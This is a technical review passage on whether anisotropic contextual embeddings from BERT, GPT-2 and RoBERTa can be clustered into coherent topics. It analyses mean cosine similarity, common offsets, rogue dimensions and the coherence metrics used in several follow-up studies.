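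On the other two collections, they used BERT's layer 12 and GPT-2's layer 11, after reducing the vectors to 100 dimensions. With 500 clusters, both models had higher external coherence than LDA on the court opinions and about the same on the reviews. With fewer clusters, LDA scored highest. Yearly token counts for each BERT cluster showed that unions took up a shrinking share of Supreme Court opinions after the 1980s, while patents and firearms took up a growing one. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) notes that some clustering methods produce topics but don't measure how much of each topic a document contains. Token clustering allows this measurement, because every token that remains after filtering belongs to both a document and a cluster.

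The evidence for the failures is more limited because it comes only from the 1,000 Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's layer 12 and RoBERTa were not included in the later tests on opinions and reviews.

### GPT-2's layer 12 failed, but not quite as predicted

As predicted, the clusters from GPT-2's layer 12 closely resembled each other, and Thompson and Mimno describe them as echoing Wikipedia's general word distribution. But the clusters also had low word entropy, whereas complete collapse would give the highest possible average entropy. Thompson and Mimno didn't comment on this mismatch or compare the exclusivity scores with 1/*K*, so the result shows that the clusters overlap heavily, but not that word and cluster are independent.

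Low entropy and low exclusivity can occur together if most clusters share the same few common words. For example, a collection might have four word types, two that make up 40% of the tokens each and two that make up 10% each. If 49 of 50 clusters contain only the two common words, in equal parts, and the last cluster contains the two rare ones, each cluster has an entropy of 0.69, well below the collection's 1.19. The common words have an exclusivity of 1/49, almost as low as under complete collapse. A list of top words would show the same common words for almost every cluster, which could easily look like the background distribution.

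This would require k-means to separate common words from rare ones without separating the common words from each other. It is only a guess for GPT-2, since the paper gives no examples of the failed clusters. Different words still have different vectors in this layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the distance between a word type's average vector and the overall centre in GPT-2's last layer is about 0.3 times the centre's length.

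#### Why internal coherence was misleading

The failed GPT-2 clusters did fairly well on internal coherence because that score favours common words, whether or not they are related. Two unrelated words that each occur in 250 of the 1,000 articles, the most the filter allows, would share about 62 articles by chance, so their pair contributes log(62/250), or about −1.4. Two rarer words that each occur in eight articles and share two of them contribute about the same amount, log(2/8). Yet the rarer words are far more closely related, since by chance they would almost never share even one article.

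External coherence corrects for word frequency by dividing by the frequency of both words. For the same article counts, its formula gives 0 for the unrelated pair and 3.4 for the related one. A cluster that repeats the most common words can therefore have good internal coherence but poor external coherence, which is the pattern in GPT-2's layer 12.

The same formula may explain why, at *K* = 500, the clusters from GPT-2's layer 10 had by far the lowest internal coherence of all, even though their external coherence was better than LDA's. Thompson and Mimno suggest that this layer relies more on what GPT-2 learned in training than on the collection. The smoothing constant could greatly magnify such an effect. If a word occurs in ten articles and shares one of them with another word, the pair contributes −2.3. If they share none, it contributes −29.9, as much as 13 pairs of the first kind.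 With a constant of 1, the pair that shares no article would contribute only −2.3, so the tiny constant increases the penalty for words that never occur together, although Thompson and Mimno write that it reduces it.

Missing pairs are likely in fine-grained clusters of alternatives, such as the names of obscure chemicals or villages, which belong together but seldom appear in the same article. Fewer pairs would be missing from the much larger newspaper collection. Layer 10's low score is therefore weak evidence that its clusters were bad.

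### RoBERTa failed in all three layers

RoBERTa's clusters had high word entropy and very low exclusivity, so they fit the pattern expected from collapse better than GPT-2's do. But RoBERTa also produced many tiny clusters, which would not occur under complete collapse. One contained only "game", "games" and "Game", another only "ago", and a third only a single symbol. A cluster with three word types has an entropy of at most 1.1, so cluster and word were closely linked, at least for these words.

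With 500 clusters, 25 to 50 of RoBERTa's had too few valid words for a coherence score, depending on the layer. The figure was about 10 for BERT and 7 for GPT-2's layer 11. These exclusions inflate RoBERTa's average coherence because they leave out its narrowest clusters. RoBERTa's very general clusters can also score well on internal coherence, for the same reason as GPT-2's.

Thompson and Mimno argue that the tiny clusters used up some of the available centres, leaving the other tokens to share fewer, more general clusters. That can't be the main cause, because RoBERTa still had 450 of its 500 clusters left, and BERT produced good topics with only 50. Compressing the vectors to 100 coordinates removed the tiny clusters from BERT and GPT-2, but the published compression results don't include RoBERTa, which would have been the most interesting test.

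The researchers found no clear cause for RoBERTa's failure. The way the software splits words is an unlikely cause, because GPT-2 uses the same scheme. The common offset is a better candidate. In Timkey and van Schijndel's estimates, the four layers that failed have mean cosines from 0.69 to 0.885, while the five that worked range from 0.37 to 0.64. This is only suggestive, because layers of the same model aren't independent cases and 0.69 is far from near-perfect similarity. The partition ratio doesn't predict the outcome. By Rajaee and Pilehvar's figures, RoBERTa's layer 12, which failed, is far more isotropic than GPT-2's layer 11, which worked.

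### Later experiments with BERT and RoBERTa

The closest follow-ups change the clustering algorithm, the vectors or the scores, so they test parts of the result without repeating it.

Human judgement provides good evidence that clustering works in BERT's layer 12. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) grouped about 210,000 tokens from news articles into 1,000 clusters using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. Three annotators then read 279 of the clusters, along with the words' original sentences, and found 243 (87%) meaningful. Some distinctions were surprisingly fine, with decimal numbers used as percentages in one cluster and those used for sums of money in another.

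The percentage would be more informative alongside ratings of random groups of words. "Meaningful" also covered any shared property, including the same ending or a capital letter, so the result doesn't show that 87% of the clusters were themes. Of all 1,000 clusters, 297 matched a part of speech and only 39 matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning. The earlier experiment also found grammatical clusters.

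Dalvi and colleagues also tried assigning new tokens to the cluster with the nearest centre, as k-means does. The assignments were inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular shapes. So BERT's layer 12 may contain groups that k-means can capture only roughly.

#### A case against clustering BERT's vectors

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came to a much less favourable conclusion about BERT in *Topic Discovery via Latent Space Clustering of Pretrained Language Model Representations*. They plotted 3,000 token vectors from news articles and 3,000 from restaurant and business reviews, and saw no clearly separated clusters in either plot. They say that k-means gives poor and unstable results with a typical number of clusters, such as 100.

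The instability is compatible with Thompson and Mimno's findings. Their scores are averages over ten runs, so they measure how good the clusters were but not whether each run produced the same ones. K-means can also divide a continuous cloud of points into useful regions, so a lack of visible gaps doesn't mean the clusters are useless.

Meng and colleagues explain the poor results with a theorem. According to the theorem, training BERT to predict hidden words assumes that the vectors come from a Gaussian mixture, with one bell-shaped group for each of the roughly 30,000 items in BERT's vocabulary. If so, 100 clusters would be far too few to fit the data, while 30,000 clusters would mostly contain one word each.

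The connection to Gaussian mixtures is real. Suppose that the vectors of each word *w* form a round group of variance 1 around a centre $e_w$, and that the word makes up a share $\pi_w$ of all tokens. The probability that a vector *h* belongs to word *w* is then

$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{\pi_w \exp\!\big(e_w \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_w\|^2\big)}{\sum_v \pi_v \exp\!\big(e_v \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_v\|^2\big)}$$

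This has the same form as the softmax with which BERT predicts words. But the formula only determines how likely each word is at a given point *h*, not how many vectors lie near that point. The vectors could form one continuous cloud and still produce the same probabilities, so the training objective allows 30,000 groups without requiring them. Even if the groups exist, k-means could merge neighbouring ones into one cluster with a sensible theme, as it did with "rock", "jazz" and "punk".

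#### RoBERTa with a different algorithm

RoBERTa looks better under the same hierarchical method in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the method to every layer of seven models, using news text with 25,000 word types and ten occurrences of each. They checked whether at least 90% of a cluster matched a single category, such as a part of speech, a word ending or a WordNet class. Averaged over layers, 50.1% of RoBERTa's clusters met this threshold, compared with 47.2% for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, which is also the version in the Wikipedia experiment.

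Clusters with the same mix of words as the whole corpus would combine nouns, verbs and names, and would rarely pass such a test. So RoBERTa's vectors can form distinct groups. This is consistent with the earlier failure, because the average covers all layers and could hide a problem in the last three. Two differences in method should also help RoBERTa. This method measures straight-line distance, which an offset shared by all the vectors doesn't change, and it uses equal numbers of occurrences, which prevents a few common words from dominating the clusters.

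Dalvi and colleagues also clustered RoBERTa and found that its clusters matched parts of speech better than BERT's did, but matched WordNet categories considerably less well. So RoBERTa's clusters in the Wikipedia experiment might have been partly grammatical. If several clusters of verbs differed only in grammatical context, each would contain many words and share most of them with the others, which would give high entropy and low exclusivity. The part-of-speech scores could have tested this, but Thompson and Mimno report them only for LDA, BERT and GPT-2.

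### Attention weights and newer models

In *Topics in Contextualised Attention Embeddings*, Talebpour, Garcia Seco de Herrera and Jameel (2023) asked why a model with no built-in notion of topics produces topic-like clusters. They clustered BERT's attention weights instead of its token vectors, and averaged each word's weights over all its occurrences, so a word type belonged to the same clusters wherever it appeared. On a collection of about 18,000 newsgroup posts, 50 clusters from layer 11 had a coherence of 0.503, close to LDA's best score of 0.518. They conclude that attention plays a key role in forming the clusters.

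Talebpour and colleagues credit the later layers, but their figures give little support for this. Layer 1 scored 0.502, practically the same as layer 11. In every layer, a BERT cluster's top 20 words typically included 16 or 17 that also appeared in an LDA topic. Some of these shared words, such as "nntp" and "organisation", come from standard newsgroup headers, so part of the overlap probably reflects words that occur in nearly every post. The researchers left entropy and exclusivity for later work, and without those scores a set of repetitive clusters can look successful. They obtained these results with Gaussian mixtures, whereas K-means on the same weights produced incoherent clusters that shared almost no words with LDA.

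The clustering failure in layer 12 of GPT-2 applies to the small version. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), Su and Collier found that the last layers of the large and XL versions are close to isotropic. If high cosine similarity causes the failure, those layers should form better clusters.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) still clusters last-layer tokens, both in the newer models Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B and in BERT and RoBERTa, on the grounds that the last layer tends to be the most relevant to a model's task. Llama and Qwen predict the next token, as GPT-2 does, and in GPT-2 the last layer was the only one of the three layers tested that failed.

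## Does near-perfect cosine similarity by itself destroy clusters?

Near-perfect cosine similarity does not by itself destroy clusters. Thompson and Mimno's argument would hold if all vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, because every pair of tokens would then have the same cosine similarity. Otherwise, a high mean cosine shows only that the tokens share a large common offset. The offset shrinks the differences between tokens by nearly the same factor, so it mostly preserves their relative sizes, which clustering depends on. GPT-2's last layer did produce bad clusters, as Thompson and Mimno predicted, but probably for a different reason.

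### What a common offset does to cosines

Write each token's vector as the common offset *m*, of length *M*, plus a small deviation of its own. The part of the deviation that lies along *m* changes the vector's length but hardly affects its direction, so cosine similarity nearly ignores it. Let *p* and *q* be the parts perpendicular to *m* for two tokens. Their cosine is then

$$\cos = \frac{M^2 + p \cdot q}{\sqrt{M^2 + \|p\|^2}\,\sqrt{M^2 + \|q\|^2}}$$

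When *p* and *q* are short compared with *M*, this is close to

$$1 + \frac{p \cdot q}{M^2} - \frac{\|p\|^2}{2M^2} - \frac{\|q\|^2}{2M^2} = 1 - \frac{\|p - q\|^2}{2M^2}$$

So the cosine falls short of 1 by the squared distance between the two deviations, divided by twice the squared length of the offset. Doubling the offset cuts every shortfall to a quarter, so the ranking of pairs by similarity stays the same.

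The same holds for whole clusterings. Spherical k-means looks for the clusters with the highest total cosine between tokens and their centres. For *N* tokens, where $p_i$ is the deviation of token *i* and $c_i$ is the average deviation in its cluster, that total is

$$\sum_i \cos \approx N - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_i \|p_i - c_i\|^2$$

Ordinary k-means minimises the sum on the right. *M* only multiplies that sum, so the best clustering is the same whether the offset is 10 or 1,000 times as long as the deviations. The mean cosine can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 without changing which tokens are grouped together.

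For ordinary k-means, no approximation is necessary, because the offset cancels out of every distance.

The approximation is good only when the mean cosine is high. For two tokens whose deviations are equally long and perpendicular, it gives 0.87 when their true cosine is 0.885, the mean for GPT-2's layer 12, but 0 when their true cosine is 0.5. The argument about near-perfect similarity concerns layers where the mean cosine is high, so the approximation works there.

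Spherical k-means compares only the directions of the deviations when there is no offset, but a large offset makes it compare their positions, so their lengths count as well. Suppose one theme has tokens at (100, 5) and (100, 1), and another has tokens at (100, −1) and (100, −5). After we subtract the offset (100, 0), the two themes point in opposite directions, and cosine similarity separates them perfectly. With the offset in place, the best three clusters put (100, 1) and (100, −1) together because they are the closest pair. An offset can therefore mix themes among tokens near the centre, but the tokens further out still form clean clusters.

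### Two themes and an irrelevant coordinate

Suppose a collection has two equally common themes, with the tokens of one at (10, 1) and those of the other at (10, −1). Two tokens have a cosine of 1 if they share a theme and about 0.98 if they don't, so the mean cosine is about 0.99. K-means with two clusters still separates the themes without error.

If we add a third coordinate that is 5 for half the tokens of each theme and −5 for the other half, the points become (10, ±1, ±5) and the mean cosine falls to 100/126, or 0.79. This coordinate might reflect a word's position in the text, for example. The vectors are now less anisotropic by the usual measure, but the theme no longer determines which tokens are similar.

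| Pair of tokens | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same theme, same third coordinate | 1 |
| Different theme, same third coordinate | 0.98 |
| Same theme, different third coordinate | 0.60 |
| Different theme, different third coordinate | 0.59 |

With two clusters, k-means splits the tokens on the third coordinate, so each cluster holds the two themes in equal parts, as the whole collection does. The clusters don't separate the themes at all at a mean cosine of 0.79, although they separated them perfectly at 0.99.

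Subtracting the offset from these points would lower the mean cosine to 0, but the clusters would still split on the third coordinate because it varies five times as much as the one that carries the theme. Tokens that share only the third coordinate would then have a cosine of 0.92, and tokens that share only the theme would have a cosine of −0.92.

Using more clusters can separate the themes. With four clusters, each of the four points gets its own. If the third coordinate is instead spread evenly between −5 and 5, ordinary k-means keeps cutting it into slices, and separating the themes gives a better fit only with more than five clusters. The number needed grows quickly with more such coordinates. Assuming that the clusters divide them into equal cubes, it takes about 56 clusters with three irrelevant coordinates and about 650 with five. Thompson and Mimno used at most 500, so five irrelevant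 directions could keep even their largest models from separating a theme.

### When rounding makes the argument true

Near-perfect similarity can destroy clusters if the computer rounds the cosines. In half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits, the representable values just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If we lengthen the offset in the first example from 10 to 100, tokens of different themes have a cosine of 0.9998. Half precision rounds this to 1, so all tokens look identical. In single precision, which uses 32 bits, this happens only if the offset exceeds about 8,000.

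Many newer models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, whose steps just below 1 are about 0.004, so an offset of 32 is enough to erase the difference between the themes. Macocco and colleagues ran six of their eight models in one of these two formats, so the problem could easily arise in practice. Converting the vectors to single precision before computing cosines solves it if the offset and the themes occupy separate coordinates, as they do here. If they share coordinates, rounding in storage may already have erased the difference, since bfloat16 numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart.

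Rounding can't explain the failure of GPT-2's last layer. Its mean cosine of 0.885 is more than 200 half-precision steps below 1.

The offset could also affect the choice of starting centres. Thompson and Mimno used spherical k-means++, which tends to pick starting centres that differ from those already chosen. If the software measures this difference as 1 minus the cosine, the offset shrinks all the differences by the same factor and doesn't affect the choice. If it adds a constant to the difference, a high mean cosine makes the choice almost random. Later rounds of k-means can correct a poor start, but not always.

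### Do the nine clustered layers fit?

Thompson and Mimno clustered nine layers, all of which Timkey and van Schijndel also measured. The table lists these layers by mean cosine. The *r*² columns come from the coordinate-removal test, where a low value means the one or three removed coordinates largely determine which tokens look alike.

| Layer | Mean cosine | *r*², one removed | *r*², three removed | Clusters |
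|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 0.213 | 0.214 | Good |
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.396 | 0.119 | 0.123 | Good |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.498 | 0.947 | 0.428 | Mostly good |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.046 | 0.048 | Good |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 0.967 | 0.352 | Good |
| RoBERTa, layer 10 | 0.689 | 0.575 | 0.281 | Bad |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.696 | 0.591 | 0.319 | Bad |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.566 | 0.301 | Bad |
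| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.232 | Bad |

Mean cosine perfectly separates the layers that worked from those that failed, but this is weaker support for Thompson and Mimno than it looks. If the nine layers were independent, the chance of such a clean split would be 1 in 126. Because BERT's three layers behave alike, and so do RoBERTa's, counting four cases is more realistic: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2's layers 10 and 11, and GPT-2's layer 12. The chance is then 1 in 6. The closest values in the two groups are also only 0.05 apart, and a different sample of text could shift either by more than that.

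If irrelevant coordinates cause collapse, *r*² should predict the outcome better. Across all nine layers it doesn't, because BERT has good clusters despite having the lowest values in the last *r*² column. Without BERT, *r*² after removing three coordinates also orders the remaining layers perfectly. GPT-2's layers 10 and 11 have the highest values, and the four layers that failed have the lowest. So BERT needs explaining, especially layer 11, where a single coordinate accounts for nearly all the variation in cosine similarity.

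A likely reason is that Thompson and Mimno filtered the tokens before clustering, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel computed *r*² on ordinary text, including punctuation. The clustered tokens therefore included no full stops and very few first tokens, the two kinds of token to which rogue dimensions respond strongly. If BERT's dominant coordinate mainly separates these tokens from the rest, the filter removed most of that coordinate's variation before k-means ran.

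A small group of unusual tokens can produce a very low *r*². Suppose that full stops make up 5% of tokens and have a cosine of 0 with every other token, while cosines among the other tokens average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The contrast between full stops and other tokens accounts for about 90% of the variance in cosine similarity. Removing the coordinate that creates this contrast would leave an *r*² of about 0.1, although the similarities among the other 95% of tokens would hardly change.

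This explanation is an inference, since neither study measured *r*² on the filtered tokens, but it also fits BERT's exclusivity, which was at least as high as that of the LDA topic models. If BERT's dominant coordinate had still divided the remaining tokens into two groups, k-means would probably have found many themes twice, once in each group, and exclusivity would have been low.

Thompson and Mimno filtered the tokens for GPT-2 and RoBERTa in the same way, so the dominant coordinates in the layers that failed would have to vary among the remaining words too. Recomputing *r*² on the filtered tokens would show whether they do.

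Mean cosine may work as a warning sign because rogue dimensions tend to have both a large mean, which raises the cosines, and a large variance, which harms the clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel also compared the cosine similarities of word vectors with human ratings of word similarity, and their results support this explanation. In GPT-2's last layer, subtracting the mean vector hardly improved the match, while standardisation, which also gives every coordinate the same variance, improved it considerably. If the common offset were the main problem, subtracting it should have been enough.

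### Does GPT-2's last layer describe the next word?

GPT-2 uses each token's final vector to predict the next word. By layer 12, the vector for "part" in "part of the city" may therefore mostly represent the expected "of". Clusters would then group tokens by the expected next word, so a list of each cluster's top current words would look muddled, whatever the mean cosine similarity.

The best evidence for such a shift comes from Voita, Sennrich and Titov's *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019). They trained six-layer transformers of the same design on the same text, some to predict the next word and others to predict hidden words, as BERT does. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common word pieces, grouped each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters with a version of k-means, and estimated the mutual information between a token's cluster and its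 word.

With each layer of the next-word models, clusters contained less information about the current word and more about the next word. In the hidden-word models, information about the current word also fell at first, but it recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues confirmed the pattern by examining nearest neighbours. Occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in the upper layers of the next-word models but stayed separate in the hidden-word models.

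This would explain the difference between BERT and GPT-2 at layer 12. But the models were smaller than GPT-2 and trained on sentences from translation datasets, so the shift may occur at a different depth in GPT-2.

More recent models show the same shift. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) matched vectors from each layer of Gemma-2-2B to the closest words in the model's vocabulary. In a passage containing "musical chord into", the vector for "chord" matched "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10 and the next word, "into", from layer 18. But the vector for "musical" still matched "musical" in layer 20. Across 1,000 text sequences, the shift was gradual and centred on about layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B also shifted, though at different depths.

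At the same relative depth, GPT-2's shift would come around layer 8, yet its layers 10 and 11 produced good clusters. Perhaps a partly shifted layer can still cluster well, because words that play similar roles often have similar continuations. GPT-2's cluster with "knew", "discovers" and "learned" might exist because "that" can follow all three. This would also explain why GPT-2's clusters were grammatically purer than BERT's.

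Lys and colleagues also trained small 12-layer GPT-2-style models that could learn where to weaken the direct path carrying the current word's vector upwards. The models weakened it mainly at the last layer, which would fit a sudden change between layers 11 and 12. But scores improved by less than one point on each of four benchmarks. When they instead weakened the path at one fixed layer, the first layer worked best and the last second best.

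GPT-2's failure is harder to explain this way. If the clusters followed the next word and ignored the current one, each would contain a wide variety of current words and have high word entropy, but Thompson and Mimno found low word entropy in GPT-2's layer 12. Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates from this layer's vectors and found that occurrences of the same word were then clearly more alike than random words. So the vector still contains information about the current word, even if it also contains a prediction of the next one.

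A simple way to test whether the clusters group tokens by the next word would be to count which words follow the tokens in each cluster. If so, those words should vary much less within a cluster than across the whole collection.

### Does it reflect word frequency?

A language model also has to represent that some words are common in any context. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 does this partly with the bias of its final layer normalisation, a fixed vector that the model adds to every token's vector just before it scores the candidate words. The bias adds its dot product with a word's output vector to that word's score. In the small GPT-2, these dot products have a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency.

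Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the bias and compared the model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text. With the bias in place, the divergence between the two was 0.14 for all four sizes of GPT-2, where 0 means an exact match. The table also includes the last-layer results from Su and Collier's study of the same four models.

| GPT-2 size | Divergence without bias | Perplexity with bias | Perplexity without bias | Last layer |
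|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 | Mean cosine above 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 | Mean cosine above 0.90 |
| Large | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 | Close to isotropic |
| XL | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 | Close to isotropic |

The two sizes that rely most on the bias are also the two with a high mean cosine. This is only a correlation across four models, but the bias could plausibly cause the high cosine. Hugging Face's library includes the bias in the vectors it returns for GPT-2's layer 12 but not in those for layer 11, so a long bias would raise the mean cosine only in the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues don't report how long the bias is compared with the token vectors, so its share of the common offset is unknown.

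BERT has a similar bias, and removing it raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39. But BERT adds it in a separate prediction component after layer 12, so it isn't part of the vectors that researchers cluster.

The frequency bias could explain much of the difference in mean cosine between the last layers of BERT and GPT-2, but it explains the bad clusters less easily. It adds the same vector to every token's embedding, so ordinary k-means would give the same clusters with or without it. Spherical k-means would at worst mix the tokens near the centre.

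The outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found in the last layers of newer models also act mostly as an offset. In Pythia-12B, they push the prediction towards "the" about as strongly when the model is about to predict "States" as when it is about to predict "the", so the remaining dimensions have to outweigh them whenever a rarer word fits better. Large values in the bias of this model's final normalisation often fall on the same dimensions, as one would expect if the model uses both to represent word frequency.

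#### Frequency signals that vary between tokens

A frequency signal can harm clusters only if it differs from token to token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe such a signal in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They found some units in the last block's feed-forward network in Pythia 410M that raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These units can move the model's prediction towards or away from the general word frequencies. The model's predictions tend to be closer to those frequencies when it is uncertain.

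If GPT-2 uses its last block in the same way, its layer 12 vectors would spread out along a frequency direction according to how predictable the next word is. Predictability has little to do with a token's theme, so this direction would act like the third coordinate in the example above. It would also be absent from layer 11, which is consistent with the sudden failure at layer 12. No one has shown that the direction varies enough to dominate the clusters.

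Stolfo and colleagues found a second mechanism in GPT-2 small. A few units in the last block have large output weights but hardly affect the word scores directly, because their output lies along about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. This output makes the token's vector longer, so the final normalisation divides the whole vector by a larger number. This moves all the word scores closer together and makes the prediction less confident.

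This mechanism could harm clusters even though it hardly changes which word the model predicts. When these units are active, the normalisation shrinks the rest of the token's vector, but the model adds the frequency bias afterwards at full size. Tokens with an uncertain next word would then move towards the common centre, whatever their theme, like the points (100, 1) and (100, −1) in the earlier example. The nearly ignored directions might also vary widely, which would match Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the three coordinates dominating cosine similarity in this layer barely influence GPT-2's predictions. This isn't certain, because Stolfo and colleagues merged the gains of the final normalisation into the output matrix for their analysis. If those gains are small, the same directions may be weak in the layer 12 vectors.

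Clustering GPT-2's vectors from just before the final normalisation would help to identify what makes the final clusters poor. If those vectors cluster well, the cause is probably the normalisation and its bias, and if they cluster badly, it is probably the last block.

None of this explains RoBERTa's results, because RoBERTa is trained to predict hidden words, so its top layers aren't trained to represent the next word. Like BERT, it also has a separate prediction component after layer 12. The recovery of word identity that Voita and colleagues saw in their hidden-word models might account for some of RoBERTa's tiny clusters, but BERT was trained on the same task and produced far fewer of them.

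## Can anisotropic vectors still form good clusters?

Anisotropic vectors can form good clusters, and the best evidence comes from document vectors. In 80 comparisons with BERT and RoBERTa, Ait-Saada and Nadif found almost no correlation between isotropy and the quality of document clusters. Other researchers argue that tight clusters require anisotropy. That holds when there are few clusters, but their argument concerns uneven variance, while Thompson and Mimno's concerns near-perfect cosine similarity, which comes from a common offset.

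### Clustering whole documents

Ait-Saada and Nadif used five collections of documents labeled by category. The smallest had 2,225 BBC news articles in 5 categories, and the largest had 12,000 DBPedia texts in 14. They represented each document with one vector, either taken from the last layer or averaged over all layers.

The researchers clustered the raw vectors and three versions reduced to 10 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors are most spread out. Whitened PCA also rescales them so that the spread is equal in each. UMAP computes a new layout that keeps close neighbours close. They ran ordinary and spherical k-means on every version and compared the clusters with the documents' category labels using normalised mutual information (NMI). NMI is 0 if knowing a document's cluster gives no information about its category, and 1 if clusters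 and categories match exactly.

| Version | Isotropy compared with raw vectors | Clusters compared with raw vectors |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Lower in all cases | About as good |
| Whitened PCA | Much higher | Better |
| UMAP | Lower in most cases | Best |

Averaging all layers also gave better clusters than using the last layer, although the averaged vectors were less isotropic. Across all 80 combinations, the correlation between NMI and isotropy (1 minus the mean cosine) was −0.05 for k-means and −0.09 for spherical k-means. With other measures of isotropy and cluster quality, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.07.

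A correlation near zero doesn't prove that isotropy has no effect. In one example that Ait-Saada and Nadif plot, the raw vectors have an isotropy of 0.5 and a clustering score of 0.2. One transformation raises isotropy to 0.88 and the score to 0.58, while another lowers isotropy to 0.13 and raises the score to 0.73. The correlation across the three points is only −0.27, even though both transformations improved clustering a lot. The 80 cases also mix collections of different difficulty, which could hide a relationship within each collection. The result therefore shows that isotropy predicts cluster quality poorly, but not what would happen if isotropy alone changed.

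The low isotropy of the UMAP vectors is partly arbitrary. UMAP fits the distances between points, so moving the layout away from the origin would raise the mean cosine without worsening the fit, and ordinary k-means would return the same clusters. Spherical k-means is a more demanding test because it depends on the origin, but Ait-Saada and Nadif report that lower isotropy had a negligible effect on its results too. This would be expected if a large offset makes spherical k-means behave like ordinary k-means.

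The PCA result has a similar explanation. The paper's formula doesn't subtract the mean vector, so the strongest direction is probably close to the common offset. Keeping that direction and dropping hundreds of weaker ones raises the mean cosine but may hardly change the distances between documents.

### Do tight clusters require uneven variance?

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a set of vectors can't be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters. They measure isotropy with IsoScore, which is highest when the variance is equal in all directions, and clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, the silhouette compares *a*, the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, with *b*, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

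$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A point's silhouette score is 1 if all members of its cluster coincide, and near 0 if the point is about as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster.

The argument reduces both scores to sums over pairs of points. A high silhouette requires large distances between clusters and small ones within them, so they replace it with

$$O_S = \sum_{x,y} s(x,y)\,\|x-y\|^2$$

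where *s* is −1 for two points in the same cluster and +1 otherwise. For isotropy, they collect the variances along the principal axes into a list $V_1, \dots, V_d$. IsoScore is highest when this list, treated as a vector, points in the same direction as a list of ones. The cosine between the two lists is

$$\frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i V_i^2}}$$

Mickus and Attieh then drop the denominator. The numerator is the total variance, which is proportional to the sum of squared distances over all pairs:

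$$O_I = \sum_{x,y} \|x-y\|^2$$

Two points in the same cluster should be close together to maximise $O_S$ but far apart to maximise $O_I$. The paper concludes that both can be maximised only if no two points share a cluster.

Dropping the denominator, which the paper lists as a limitation, invalidates the argument. Doubling every coordinate multiplies $O_I$ by four but leaves IsoScore unchanged, so $O_I$ measures how widely the points spread, not how evenly. A counterexample is four clusters, one at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with every member exactly at its cluster's point. The variance is 1 in both directions, so IsoScore is 1, and the silhouette is also 1.

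A narrower claim is true. If each of *K* clusters shrinks to a single point, the data span at most *K* − 1 dimensions. Rudman and colleagues proved that data filling *k* of *d* dimensions evenly have an IsoScore of (*k* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so perfectly tight clusters can score at most

$$\frac{K-2}{d-1}$$

| Perfectly tight clusters in 768 dimensions | Highest possible IsoScore |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.003 |
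| 50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.65 |
| 769 | 1 |

The conflict is therefore severe for a handful of clusters, but much milder for the 500 that Thompson and Mimno used at most.

Real clusters also have some width, which weakens the conflict further. Take two round clusters in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres at −3 and 3 along one coordinate. A cut halfway between the centres misplaces only about 0.1% of the points, and k-means should find nearly that cut given enough data. The IsoScore is still 0.91. The silhouette is only about 0.01, because the other 767 coordinates add about the same large distance to nearly every pair of points. So in high dimensions, a low silhouette doesn't mean the clusters are hard to find.

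#### The experiments

To test the argument, Mickus and Attieh trained a linear classifier on existing sentence and word vectors, adjusting the vectors along with the classifier. Over 1,000 updates, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell.

| Task | Correlation between silhouette and IsoScore |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentences | −0.81 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | −0.88 |
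| Parts of speech | −0.95 |
| Broad word meanings | −0.98 |

They repeated the experiment with three sentence models on eight further tasks, and every correlation was below −0.83.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each one is a correlation between two quantities measured during the same training run, and if one rises steadily while the other falls, the correlation will be strongly negative whatever the reason. Most of the tasks also have only two or three labels, so IsoScore has to fall towards zero as the clusters tighten. The experiments support the narrow claim about few clusters, but they don't test hundreds of clusters or the vectors a model produces for new text.

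They also do not conflict with Thompson and Mimno. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes neither IsoScore nor the silhouette, so a set of vectors can have a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 and any IsoScore from 0 to 1.

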